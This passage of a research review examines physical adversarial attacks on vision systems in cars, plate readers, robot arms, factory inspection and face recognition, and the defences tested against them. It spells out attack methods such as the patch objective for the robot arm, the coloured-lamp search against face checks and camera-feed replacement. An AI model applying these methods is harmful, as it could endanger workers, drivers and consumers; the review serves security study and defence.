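The low speed probably made the sign harder to hide, because the cars had more time to detect it. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with about three seconds at 35 mph. In the formula, with a storage time of one second, slowing from 30 to 5 mph cuts SIB's success with a known model from 70% to 12%. The real effect is likely smaller, because the extra frames are very similar to one another. The researchers regard the transfer estimates in the table, which average 12.6% over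 a pass, as consistent with the 6.67% on the cars. But those estimates assume normal road speeds, so the two figures agree less closely than they seem to.

The comparison with 51.6% has a similar problem. The original papers did not count whole passes by a car, so the drop comes from both a stricter measure and unfamiliar models.

All the attacks relied on transfer from other models, so an attacker who extracted a car's model, or bought the same car and tried hundreds of patterns on it, might do much better. The selection also left out the redesigned attacks from the 2023 simulation, because nobody had shown that they transfer between models in the physical world.

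The researchers estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. They counted all sales by the five candidate brands, including the one they did not test, and assumed that one model represents everything its brand sold. Removing the untested brand would lower the estimate to between 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it was. The stop-sign weakness in Car 2 may no longer exist, because manufacturers update their software and the researchers reported their findings to all four.

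Before this study, two teams had tried printed sign attacks on commercial vehicles, one on a Tesla and the other on a car they did not identify. Wang and colleagues confirmed with both teams that they had tried each attack only once. A single try can show that an effect is possible, but not whether it would happen again.

### A patterned car and a plate reader

In August 2026, the security specialist Bill Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a Flock camera at the Def Con conference in Las Vegas. Flock Safety's cameras photograph passing vehicles and read their number plates, and many US police forces search the results. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). The camera still recorded the car, and Swearingen claimed only that the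 software did not register it as a vehicle.

A later video by Donut Media, the motoring channel that helped Swearingen wrap the car, shows more mixed results. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. Swearingen says the camera saves a photograph only if its confidence is at least 75%. With the pattern on the body alone, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only when the team covered the windows too.

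Drivers need to see out of their windows, and covering them also hides one of the features that make a car look like a car, whatever is printed on the material. The obvious control is the same car with its body and windows wrapped in plain vinyl. Carscoops mentions no such test and does not say how many passes were made, so it is unclear from the video how much of the effect came from the calculated pattern and how much from hiding the windows.

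Swearingen's project, noRecognition, has published measurements only from software tests. According to Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock*, these tests simulated the printing and filming, and the attacker had full access to the models. The best result against a detector taken from an installed camera was 148 misses in 240 trials (61.7%). The project has not published the Flock camera's alert logs from Las Vegas.

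The project's headline number, 31.7 million tests, describes how much searching Swearingen did, not how often the patterns work. He ran them against 11 detection models and says that he has beaten every one. But he told Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) that he was still looking for one pattern that works across many models at once. This is the same transfer problem that defeated most of the sign attacks. He also has a commercial interest in the outcome. By the end of August, his crowdfunding campaign for patterned clothing had raised more than $130,000, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*

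A plate reader gets several chances to read a plate. Hackers who took down a Flock camera and copied its data found that it takes roughly 28 to 100 photographs when something moves into view, according to The Blaze's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026), which relays reporting by Wired and 404 Media. If one good photograph is enough, a pattern that works in 62% of images would rarely hide a car for a whole pass. How Flock combines the photographs is not public, so the camera's true performance can't be calculated from these figures, but they are a reason to doubt that the pattern would work in practice.

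Independent measurements could settle the matter, but Flock has not let the testing company IPVM examine its product, according to the ACLU of Minnesota's *Communities Should Reject Surveillance Products*. The ACLU campaigns against this kind of surveillance.

Other public tests of surveillance cameras are demonstrations too. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes watching a demonstration of a patterned shirt by Simon Weckert. An eyewitness can confirm that an effect occurred, but not how often it would occur with other people, cameras and viewing angles. Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion* reports that, at an earlier Def Con, the designer Kate Rose presented clothes printed with what look like number plates. The clothes are meant to fill a plate reader's records with false entries. This appearing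 attack needs no optimisation, since a plate reader is supposed to read anything that looks like a plate.

### A fraud that replaced the camera feed

Two public collections are good places to look for attacks outside research. MITRE ATLAS, run by the US non-profit MITRE, catalogues ways of attacking AI systems, with case studies. These include both crimes and exercises by security teams, so an entry alone does not show that anyone was harmed. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, largely from the news. Its entries usually describe what happened to people and rarely include the images that a model received.

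ATLAS includes a case in which two people in China, starting in 2018, defeated the face check that protected a local government's tax system. They obtained photographs of other people's faces, turned them into moving video, and fed the video to the verification software in place of the phone camera's picture. They did not use a perturbation. They then used a shell company to issue false invoices, in a fraud worth about $77 million.

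This technique is much simpler than an adversarial attack because the fraudsters did not have to know the model's parameters or calculate anything for each frame. As with the removal of pedestrians from a video stream, the model's output was correct for the altered input, so more robust training would not have helped.

Camera feeds are also unusually easy to replace in face verification, because the person being checked often owns the camera. To replace the feed from a roadside camera or a car, an attacker has to break into someone else's equipment. The fraud shows that criminals will replace a camera feed when doing so is easy and profitable, but it is weak evidence about the risk to vehicles or factories.

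### Why an attack might leave no record

It is harder to establish whether anyone has used an optimised perturbation to cause harm outside research. None of the product tests above is such a case. To confirm one, an investigator would need the pattern or a recording of it, the version of the model running at the time, and a repeat of the event with an ordinary pattern in its place. A police report of a car running a stop sign would not normally include any of these.

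Ordinary errors make the task even harder. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) reports that police detained a journalist after a camera wrongly flagged his car as stolen, and that 32% of the stolen-car alerts in one Los Angeles police audit were false. The camera that the hackers took apart had cropped bumper stickers, and in one case a flag patch on a motorcycle's saddlebag, as if they were number plates. No attacker was involved, but a deliberately planted false plate could look the same in the records.

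The Institute for Justice (2026), which is suing two US cities over their plate readers, estimates that Flock's cameras produce well over a billion inaccurate readings a month, based on the company's claims of 93% accuracy and more than 20 billion monthly readings. The estimate may be too high, because some of the remaining 7% may be plates the cameras missed entirely rather than misread. But even a small fraction of that many errors would be enough to hide a handful of attacks.

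An absence of reports is stronger evidence that attacks are rare if people are likely to recognise and publish them. If people did so for one attack in a hundred, 300 attacks would have about a 5% chance of producing no report. At one in five, 14 attacks would have about the same chance. These rates are invented, but the real ones surely differ between methods. A patterned sticker on a stop sign stays in public view, where drivers can photograph it and road crews can remove it. A projector or laser leaves nothing behind, and an altered video stream may leave traces only on a computer that nobody examines.

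A lack of reports would therefore be fairly good evidence that sticker attacks on road signs are not common, and much weaker evidence about attacks with light or through the video stream. It would also be better evidence about attackers' motives than about whether the attacks are feasible. Someone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can remove it or cover it with a bag, which works on people as well as on every model of car. Someone who wants to avoid a plate reader can cover the plate. Perturbations are attractive mainly when an attacker needs to keep people nearby from noticing, or wants to affect a machine but not the people around it. Such situations may become more common as more machines act without a person watching, so past records are a poor guide to how often attackers will use perturbations in future.

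## Experiments on factory, construction-site and connected-camera systems

Many factory machines act on camera images without a person checking them first. Few experiments have tested attacks on such systems. None of those described here ran on a working production line or building site, so they show what an attack on a camera could cause there but not how often such attacks happen. A trade article that repeats their results adds opinion but no new measurements.

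The harm from an attack on a camera system depends on the system's role. Some systems only warn staff, for example when a worker has no helmet, and a false warning wastes a supervisor's time. Others control a process, such as picking up parts or rejecting faulty ones, and a false command can spoil goods or send a machine to the wrong place. A few perform a safety function, such as stopping a robot when someone comes near. If that function fails, people lose a protection they are relying on.

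### A robot arm that gripped a hand

A collaborative robot shares its workspace with people. In *Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm*, Jia, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) attacked a UR10e, a common industrial arm that a company had equipped to take cards from people's hands. A camera above the gripper sent images to a YOLOv3 detector trained to find cards, and the detector repeatedly reported the position of the card's centre. The arm followed the card as it moved, and the gripper closed once the position had stayed the same for two seconds.

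The two-second rule filters out brief errors, much as a tracker does. To make the gripper close on the hand, the attacker has to both move the false position off the card and keep it still.

The attackers printed a patch and stuck it on the card. They knew the detector's parameters and the rules for moving the arm. Leaving out some thresholds, their patch minimises

Σ ( S_card + 1 / S_hand )

over a set of training photographs. S_card adds up the detector's scores in the parts of the image where it recognises the card. S_hand adds up its scores where it sees an object that it does not take for a card, which in these pictures is usually the hand. The patch therefore weakens the real card and strengthens the hand as a candidate. Fifty photographs of different cards and people were enough to calculate it.

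The patch moved the reported centre onto the hand in seven of 30 stored test images (23.33%). The researchers also report 100% success for an untargeted version, which only had to move the centre somewhere else, but they counted any movement as success. The smallest movement was half a pixel in an image 2,000 pixels wide. The average of 445 pixels is also a poor guide, because the system reported the corner of the image when the detector found nothing.

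They then ran 20 trials of each version on the real arm. With the targeted patch, the gripper hit the person's hand in five trials (25%), though with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. In the other 15, the gripper closed somewhere other than the hand or the card.

The paper reports a 90% success rate for the untargeted patch. It defines success as hitting a hand, but its combined figures add up only if the 90% counts every trial in which the patch misled the system. The arm sometimes missed the card even when the detector drew the right box, probably because the position kept jumping and messages reached the gripper late. The study reports no trials with an ordinary sticker, so some of these misses may have happened simply because the patch covered part of the card.

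The arm has 14 built-in safety functions, including an emergency stop and limits on speed and force. Jia and colleagues relied on these functions to run trials with real hands, but call them insufficient against deliberate attacks. That is fair if the aim is to prevent contact, since the limits only make the arm move more slowly and with less force. The patch could not switch the limits off because they did not depend on the camera. They would protect a person much less if the gripper were holding a blade.

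### Cameras, light curtains and laser scanners

Machines that can injure people usually have simpler sensors to stop them. A light curtain sends a row of infrared beams across an opening and stops the machine if anything blocks one. A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across the floor, times the reflections, and stops the machine if anything enters a set zone.

Neither device has to recognise a person. A patterned shirt blocks an infrared beam as well as a plain shirt does, so the attacks on detectors in this literature would not work on these devices. A fault in either device also triggers a stop. If the light source in a curtain fails, the receiver gets no light, just as it would if someone had walked through. An AI camera, however, gives the same output, no person detected, when the area is empty and when the model has missed someone. Checks on the camera's power, picture and connection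 cannot distinguish these cases.

A missed detection quickly uses up the safety distance. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in the half second a machine might take to stop. If the camera misses the person for one more second, the distance grows to 2.4 metres. In the AdvSerial clothing tests, one tracker lost a person for about three seconds, long enough to walk nearly five metres at that speed. A factory camera that tracks people in the same way could have the same weakness.

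Simpler sensors such as laser scanners stop a robot for a pallet as readily as for a person, and staff can bypass them or mount them badly. AI cameras can tell people from pallets and detect someone approaching from further away. A plant can use both, with the camera slowing the robot early and the scanner stopping it. If an attack makes the camera miss a person, the robot will not have slowed down, so the scanner's zone must be large enough for the robot to stop from full speed.

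### Helmets on a building site

Cameras that check for safety helmets are mostly used to advise staff. In 2024, Wen and AbouRizk, in *Interpretation Conflict in Helmet Recognition under Adversarial Attack*, tested how a small perturbation affects helmet recognition. They added 200 pictures of safety helmets from the internet to the training of SqueezeNet, a compact classifier. They then applied the fast gradient sign method to one other internet picture of a helmet and gradually increased the perturbation. The classifier's label changed from "safety helmet" to "pencil sharpener", and then to "wool", "mitten" and "dishrag".

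The study measures the disagreement between the model and a person as

d = −log p

where p is the probability the model gives to "safety helmet". If p falls from 0.9 to 0.1, d rises from about 0.1 to 2.3. Wen and AbouRizk found that d rose with the strength of the attack. This was to be expected, because d is the same loss that the fast gradient sign method is designed to increase.

The result is weak evidence about building sites because the model only classified a picture of a helmet. It did not have to find a worker or decide whether the helmet was on their head. The error was also the less dangerous kind, since mistaking a helmet for a mitten would cause a false warning. The experiment did not test whether an attack could make the model mistake a bare head for a helmet, which is the error that puts workers at risk.

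Wen and AbouRizk suggest that logos, stickers, writing and shadows on real helmets could mislead models in a similar way, but they did not test this. They also tried to reproduce published helmet detectors with reported accuracies above 90% and found the results on public site photographs unsatisfactory, though they give no figure. If they are right, ordinary errors may be a bigger problem for these systems than attackers.

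### Product inspection

An inspection camera photographs the same kind of part, from the same angle and under the same lamps, thousands of times a day. This should help an attacker, because an adversarial pattern does not have to work across the changes in distance and light that make stickers on road signs less effective. But the attacker needs access to the camera, its lighting or its data, since altering every part by hand would be slower than hiding a few bad ones.

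Rožanec, Montini and colleagues (2023), in *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning*, describe tests in an EU research project called STAR. Philips supplied images of a part of a baby's soother, which must be free of flaws to keep babies safe. The classifier correctly classified 93% to 98% of clean images. The fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and DeepFool each cut accuracy to below 30%, while NewtonFool cut it only to 84%. The attacks changed stored images in a test system.

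If the classifier only had to choose between good and defective, an accuracy below 30% is worse than guessing and means the attacks reversed most of its answers. On a production line where nearly every part is good, the classifier would then reject most parts, and staff would notice within minutes. An attacker who wanted to let defects through unnoticed would have to alter only the images of defective parts.

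#### Models that learn only from good parts

Many factories have few pictures of defects to train on, so they use an anomaly detector instead of a classifier. The detector learns what good parts look like and gives each new image an anomaly score. The system rejects parts that score above a threshold.

Researchers usually rate these detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen defective part scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect detector reaches 100%, guessing gives 50%, and 0% means every defective part scores lower than every good one. In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) attacked such detectors with 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent to raise the scores of good parts and lower those of defective ones. The attack could change each pixel value by up to about eight brightness levels. The table gives AUROC in percent on two public collections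 of product photographs, MVTec AD and VisA.

| Detector | MVTec AD, clean | MVTec AD, attacked | VisA, clean | VisA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 99.1 | 3.9 | 95.1 | 1.7 |
| ReContrast | 99.5 | 0.0 | 97.5 | 6.7 |
| GeneralAD | 99.2 | 13.7 | 95.9 | 14.5 |
| GLASS | 99.9 | 6.7 | 98.8 | 7.2 |
| GLASS, trained on attacked images | 84.2 | 26.7 | 83.5 | 19.9 |
| PatchGuard | 88.1 | 71.1 | 88.5 | 74.3 |

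The researchers built their own detector, PatchGuard. They created artificial defects by distorting small areas in images of good parts, then trained the detector on attacked versions of both the original and the distorted images. They also spread the model's attention over more of the image, so each part of the calculation depends less on a few small areas.

PatchGuard withstood the attack far better than the others, but it would detect defects less accurately every day the factory is not under attack. Suppose the scores of good and defective parts follow two bell curves of equal width. A detector with an AUROC of 99.9% could catch 98% of defects while rejecting about 1% of good parts. One with an AUROC of 88.1% would have to reject about 65% of good parts to catch as many defects. Real scores will not follow these curves exactly, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

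The attacked scores also reflect an unusual attacker, who knows whether each part is good or defective and raises the scores of good parts while lowering those of defective ones. An attacker who only wanted defects to pass could lower every score. The order of the scores, and so the AUROC, might then hardly change, but every part would pass because no score would reach the threshold.

Results for other robust detectors depend heavily on the attack strength the researchers chose. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) presents AdvRAD. When pixel values could change by two levels, its score fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 70.5% for carpet, from 100% to 97.8% for leather and from 100% to 99.6% for metal grids. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes a detector that needs only four example images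 of a product. Under changes of up to 16 levels, its score dropped from 97.9% to 67.0% on MVTec AD and from 88.5% to 54.3% on VisA, which is barely above guessing.

#### Poor images and human checks

An attacker who only wants inspection to fail may not need to compute an adversarial perturbation. In *RobustDefect-LLM*, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026) trained a small classifier to distinguish six kinds of steel defect. It correctly classified 99.26% of clean test images. Artificially degrading the images reduced its accuracy to 87.78% at the mildest setting and below 40% at stronger ones. The study did not test an attack, but a saboteur could also degrade images by dirtying a lens or making a lamp fail.

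Their system accepts or rejects steel based on the defect label. Scratches count as a minor defect and are accepted, while rolled-in scale counts as serious and is rejected. An attacker could therefore get badly damaged steel accepted by making the model label rolled-in scale as scratches, without hiding the damage.

The system sends a case to a person unless the model is at least 90% confident and its top two answers are at least ten percentage points apart. Both of the model's errors on clean images went to a person, but so did most of the other images. The percentages imply a test set of 270 images, of which the system decided only 33 by itself. At that rate, staff on a line making 10,000 parts a day would have to check nearly 8,800. A looser threshold would reduce that work, but attackers can aim for high confidence in the wrong answer, as Carlini and Wagner's attacks do, so confidence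 is a weaker safeguard against attacks than against ordinary problems such as dirt.

### What inspection errors cost

A hypothetical factory line makes 10,000 parts a day, 100 of them defective. Inspection normally catches 98 of the defective parts and wrongly rejects about 50 good ones, or 0.5%. An attack might cut the share of defective parts caught to about 50%, or raise the share of good parts rejected to 10%.

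| Situation | Defects let through | Good parts rejected | Total rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 2 | 50 | 148 |
| Attack that hides defects | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Attack that creates false defects | 2 | 990 | 1,088 |

The attack that hides defects lets through 25 times as many defective products, but staff see only a drop in rejects. If the true defect rate is steady, the daily number of rejects varies by only about 12 either way, so a drop of 48 would stand out on a chart. But a new batch of material can also cause a drop that large, and few people investigate when rejects fall. Some of the defects that get through, such as a misprinted logo, are only a nuisance, but a flawed soother could harm a child, and the factory may not find out until customers complain.

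False defects are easier to notice and cause losses sooner. If the line runs for 20 hours, rejects rise from about seven an hour to 54. A plant that stops the line after 20 rejects in an hour would stop it after about 22 minutes. Each half-hour stoppage would then lose 250 parts of production, in addition to the good parts already rejected. Nobody is likely to be hurt, but staff who find nothing wrong several times in a row may switch the inspection off, which would let every defect through.

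### Small models in many identical devices

Cameras and sensors in the Internet of Things (everyday equipment connected to a network) increasingly run their own vision models. To fit a model onto a cheap chip, engineers often use quantisation, which stores the model's numbers with less precision. *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (2025) describes the typical change from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, which leaves 256 possible values for each. The study measured the effect of poor images, not attacks. Quantisation alone is unlikely to stop an attacker, because the compressed model closely resembles the original and perturbations transfer best between similar models.

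Other small models reduce computation by filtering each colour or feature channel separately before combining the results. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (2026) reports that these models remain open to attack and that cleaning up the image first does not restore the right answer. The cleaning changed the models' outputs considerably for normal images but very little for attacked ones, so a device could use that difference to detect attacks.

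The smallest devices have little memory or computing power left for defences. *AdvScan* (2026) points out that existing methods of detecting attacked images while a model is running need access to the model's internals, which the buyer of a licensed model may not have. It proposes monitoring the chip's power consumption instead. Limited computing power also makes a device more vulnerable to delay attacks.

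A manufacturer usually puts the same model in every unit. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the risk this creates for models inside mobile apps. An attacker can unpack the app on their own phone, extract the model and calculate a perturbation with full knowledge of its parameters. Because every other copy is identical, the perturbation does not have to transfer to a different model. In a preliminary test, existing defences helped while the attacker did not know about them but failed once the attacker had opened one device. After that, only retraining the model with different settings helped, and doing that for every customer would be expensive.

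Zhang and colleagues propose giving each user a slightly different version of the model, with extra components, rearranged layers and altered weights. They report that this reduced the success of attacks carried over from another device by 49% on average and 81% at best. Their formula for how similar two versions remain is

cos θ = tr(Σ₁Σ₂) / √( tr(Σ₁²) · tr(Σ₂²) )

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ hold the singular values of the same layer in the two versions, and tr adds them up after multiplying. A value of 1 means that the same perturbation works best on both. If each singular value changes by at most 10%, the result cannot fall below 0.98. By this formula, small changes to the singular values would give almost no protection, so most of the benefit presumably comes from the other changes.

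Phone apps receive frequent updates, but a camera on a warehouse wall may run the same model for years. A precomputed adversarial pattern that fools the model keeps working until the model changes. Fixing the weakness can mean updating thousands of cameras, some of which may be offline or no longer supported.

The camera's network and location can also help an attacker. Some cameras send unencrypted video over the local network, so anyone on that network can record it and use the footage to design a pattern for that exact view. If the receiver doesn't check where frames come from, the attacker can also send altered ones, as in the object-removal attack on roadside video. A camera on a pole or in a corridor is easier to reach than a factory's control computer. An attacker can put a sticker on its lens, insert a device into its cable, or take it down to copy its model, as hackers did with the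 data on a Flock camera. Interference through the wiring, described earlier, is also easier at close range.

### A coloured lamp and a printed face

A face recognition system at an unattended door typically checks whether the face is live, whether the picture is good enough, and whose face it is. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) got past all three checks with an attack they call AdvColor. They held up a printed photograph of the person they wanted to impersonate and lit it with a colour-changing smart bulb.

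The attacker has to choose only three numbers, the strengths r, g and b of the red, green and blue light. To find them, the researchers simulated the lamp on a computer. The simulation turns each pixel of a stored picture into a grey value

gray = 0.3R + 0.59G + 0.11B

and replaces its colour with (r · gray, g · gray, b · gray). The search then looks for the light that most often makes the system accept the face as live, averaged over simulated changes in angle, brightness and glare, while keeping the picture good enough for the later checks. It uses only the system's yes-or-no answers.

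The search can be very short because there are so few numbers to choose. For a single picture without simulated changes, it needed 34 queries on average, against 189 for the quickest of the general-purpose attacks the researchers tried. Finding a colour that still worked when the angle and light changed took 24,315 queries. None of the other attacks worked under those conditions.

The simulated tests used 200 pictures of fake faces. The anti-spoofing model, which checks for a live face, accepted them in 0.32% of simulated conditions without the coloured light and 86.76% with it. In physical trials with printed photographs, the study reports that the attack fooled the anti-spoofing model more than 96% of the time and had an overall success rate of 88%.

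Cao and colleagues define the overall rate as the share of faces matched to the right person among those that had already passed the first two checks. If the 88% follows that definition and 96% of the photographs passed those checks, about 85% of all the photographs got through the whole system.

Anyone at the door would see the coloured light at once, but often nobody is there. The researchers also surveyed people in the industry, who rated cheap, easy, visible attacks as a greater threat than sophisticated invisible ones. This fits the Chinese tax fraud described earlier, in which the criminals simply replaced the camera feed.

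Making 24,315 attempts at the door itself, one every five seconds, would take about 34 hours, so an attacker would need to search beforehand on a copy of the model. Cao and colleagues also found colours that work for many faces, so one person could search and others could reuse the result on any door with the same model.

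## How well defences hold up when tested

A defence that stops an existing attack may fail against a modified version of it. A meaningful test therefore uses an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and designs the attack to defeat it. Real attackers may not start with that knowledge, but they can often buy the product and study it.

In *We Can Always Catch You* (2021), Liang, Li and Huang showed how much this matters by attacking their own defence, a filter that protects a YOLO person detector from printed patches. The filter uses Grad-CAM, which scores how much each part of an image contributes to a chosen output. They had noticed that patches made to hide a person contribute unusually strongly to the "person" class, so their filter paints the highest-scoring 15% of pixels grey before the image reaches the detector.

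Without the filter, the detector missed all 50 people carrying patches, and adding the filter reduced that to four (8%). The researchers then adjusted the patches to get past the filter by lowering their Grad-CAM scores while still hiding the person, and the miss rate rose to 56% (28 of 50).

Other published defences have failed in the same way. Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation, and SLAP's projected patterns got past SentiNet. Adaptive tests can also be too weak. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences still failed against better adaptive attacks than their designers had tried.

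Defences commonly fail because they block the attacker's calculation without removing the weakness. If a processing step rounds the image coarsely, for example, small changes to a pixel usually have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent can't use it to find a misleading perturbation. The perturbation still exists, and an attacker can find it by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient.

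For this reason, *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, generally accepts only models that have usable gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation while classifying. Its standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks, according to RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*. Because a fixed set can miss a weakness in a new design, the ranking also accepts results from adaptive attacks.

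### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training adds the attacker's problem to the training of the model. The developer looks for the parameters θ that solve

min_θ E [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each training image, the inner part finds the allowed perturbation δ that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the parameters to make that worst loss small on average. In practice, the developer attacks each batch of images with a few steps of projected gradient descent, updates the model on the perturbed images, and repeats the process on the next batch with the updated model. With a seven-step attack, training takes roughly eight times as much computation, but the finished model runs as fast as an ordinary one.

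The most robust CIFAR-10 network in RobustBench's model list dates from 2024. It correctly classifies 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% of attacked ones when the attack can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network scored 87.3% and 45.8%, against a weaker attack. Progress has slowed since October 2020, when a network had already reached 65.87% on attacked images. The 2024 network still mislabels more than a quarter of attacked images, on a test with tiny photographs and only ten classes.

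Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. A limit of 8/255 per pixel does not describe the changes that a sticker or the weather makes to an image. Croce and colleagues give an example in which an ordinary network classified 74.4% of images correctly in severe artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks classified 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. They note that adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image damage. But a car drives through fog far more often than it is attacked, so a developer would need to check for such losses.

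Developers can also train models on adversarial patches. In their survey of physical attacks and defences, Wei and colleagues report that training with patches in fixed positions gives too little protection, because an attacker can search for a better position. They also report that training on one kind of patch often fails to protect against others. Training on patches takes a lot of computation for large models and works poorly for small ones, including those in cheap cameras. A partial remedy for small models is to train them to imitate a large robust one.

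Results are worse for object detectors than for classifiers. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) applied RobustDet, a related method that also changes the model's design, to a Faster R-CNN detector for driving scenes. The detector's mean average precision, out of 100, rose from 0.18 to 6.2 under attack but fell from 30.2 to 19.8 on clean images. The attack could change pixel values by up to 16 levels, twice the usual limit. Chen and colleagues say better training settings might improve the result.

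### A guarantee against patches of limited size

A certified defence has a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the model's answer for a given image. The proof holds even against adaptive attackers. PatchCleanser (2022) offers this guarantee for classifiers through double masking, which covers parts of the image.

Suppose the image is 224 pixels square and the patch is at most 32 pixels square, or 2% of the image. The defender prepares 36 overlapping masks, each 64 pixels square and arranged in a 6 × 6 grid. Wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. The method then works as follows:

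1. Apply each mask on its own and classify the 36 resulting images. If all the labels agree, report that label.
2. If they disagree, take each mask that produced a minority label and add every other mask to it in turn. If all these doubly masked images still get the minority label, report it.
3. If no minority label passes this check, report the majority label.

For example, a patch might make a classifier label a stop sign as "speed limit". When the defence applies 36 masks one at a time, 35 leave enough of the patch visible to produce "speed limit", and one covers the patch and produces "stop". Adding a second mask to that one leaves the patch covered, so every image masked this way still produces "stop". The method therefore reports "stop", even though only one of the 36 single masks produced it.

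In another case, most masks weaken the patch enough that the label becomes "stop", but a few still leave it as "speed limit". When the method applies second masks to check one of those few, one covers the patch and the label changes to "stop". "Speed limit" therefore fails the check, and the method returns the majority label, "stop".

Both cases depend on the classifier labelling the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. If it does, the proof covers every patch of up to 32 pixels square, whatever its pattern or position. A tester can check this condition on labelled clean images without running an attack, by classifying 36 singly masked and 630 doubly masked versions of each. The share of images that pass is the certified accuracy. But during operation the system has neither the clean image nor the correct label, so it can't check whether the guarantee applies to the current frame.

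Certified accuracy is lower than accuracy on clean images because two masks can hide up to 16% of the image, including the part that distinguishes one sign from another. Accuracy on clean images should drop less, because most single masks leave the answer unchanged.

The defence also takes time because it must classify each frame at least 36 times. Running these classifications one after another within 33 milliseconds would leave less than a millisecond for each. A graphics processor can run many at once, but a small onboard computer may not have the capacity. Using nine masks instead of 36 would cut the work to a quarter, but each mask would have to be 96 pixels square, and two could then hide 37% of the image.

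The proof does not cover a patch larger than the assumed size, several patches that no single mask can cover, or light spread across a whole sign. A pattern covering a person's clothing would usually be too large. The survey by Wei and colleagues lists 31 patch defences, 12 of them certified. Researchers had tested all 12 only on digital images, and none was for object detectors.

### Checking whether outputs agree

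Another approach is to detect that an attack is under way. Liang and colleagues' second defence starts with a small region of the image and enlarges it step by step, running the person detector each time. Normally, if the detector finds a person in a small region, it still finds them in a larger one. When a patch is present, the detector may find a face or legs and then lose the person once the region includes the patch.

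This check caught 95 of 100 attacked images and raised no false alarms on 100 clean ones. It also caught 47 of the 50 patches redesigned to beat the filter. But nobody had redesigned them to beat this second check, so the result doesn't meet the standard the researchers applied to their first defence. The check took about 1.5 seconds per image, the length of 45 frames of video.

Chen and colleagues compare two models that process the same image. One is an object detector, and the other performs instance segmentation, which outlines each object. A detection counts as consistent if both models report the same kind of object in nearly the same place. If the detector reports N_det objects, the segmentation model reports N_seg, and M of them match, the consistency score is

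C = 2M / (N_det + N_seg)

With 10 and 8 objects and 7 matches, for example, C is 0.78. The system raises an alarm when C falls below a threshold.

The researchers tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 driving images. The best pairs reached an AUROC of 99.9%, meaning that a clean image almost always scored higher than an attacked one. Surprisingly, the models in these pairs had similar designs. An attack on one model also disrupted the other, but produced different false objects in each.

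An adaptive attacker can try to make the two models wrong in the same way. Chen and colleagues built such an attack by minimising disagreement between the models' candidate objects while maximising both models' errors. The table shows the effect on one pair of models.

| Attack | Detector's precision | Segmentation model's precision | Average consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
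| On the detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On both models | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| On both models, adaptive | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The adaptive attack raised the two models' agreement and still removed nearly all of their precision. The AUROC fell to about 95% at the strongest setting reported. The precision figures match those of a pair with dissimilar designs, so the test does not seem to show how one of the best pairs would perform. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the attack's loss function could be improved.

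A more serious limitation is that the score describes the whole image. The attacks in these tests disrupted as many detections as possible, but an attacker might want to hide just one pedestrian. If both models normally find 20 objects and the attack removes one from the detector's output, C is still 0.97, above the average for clean images. If only two objects are in view, the same attack lowers C to 0.67. Checking each object separately would avoid this, but it could raise an alarm whenever the two models disagreed about a distant car.

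The researchers also drove a test car towards a printed stop sign designed to fool the detector. The detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still found it. The system logged the attack, but the alert did not affect the driving. The sign was not designed to fool both models.

*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) describes a system for detecting attacked images. It makes ten copies of an image, altered by flipping, blurring, compression or other changes, and measures how much a classifier's answers and internal features vary across them. They tend to vary more when the image has been attacked. A separate network checks for visible signs of five kinds of attack.

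AEGIS had an average AUROC of 91.8%, ranging from 96.1% for the fast gradient sign method to 88.3% for geometric distortions. It reached 86.5% for combined attacks that were not in the training data, but Boughdiri and colleagues did not design these attacks to defeat it. An adaptive attacker could optimise a perturbation to give the same wrong answer on all ten copies, much as attackers already optimise printed patterns over many views. The tests used small stored images and no printed patterns, and the researchers did not measure whether AEGIS can keep up with live video.

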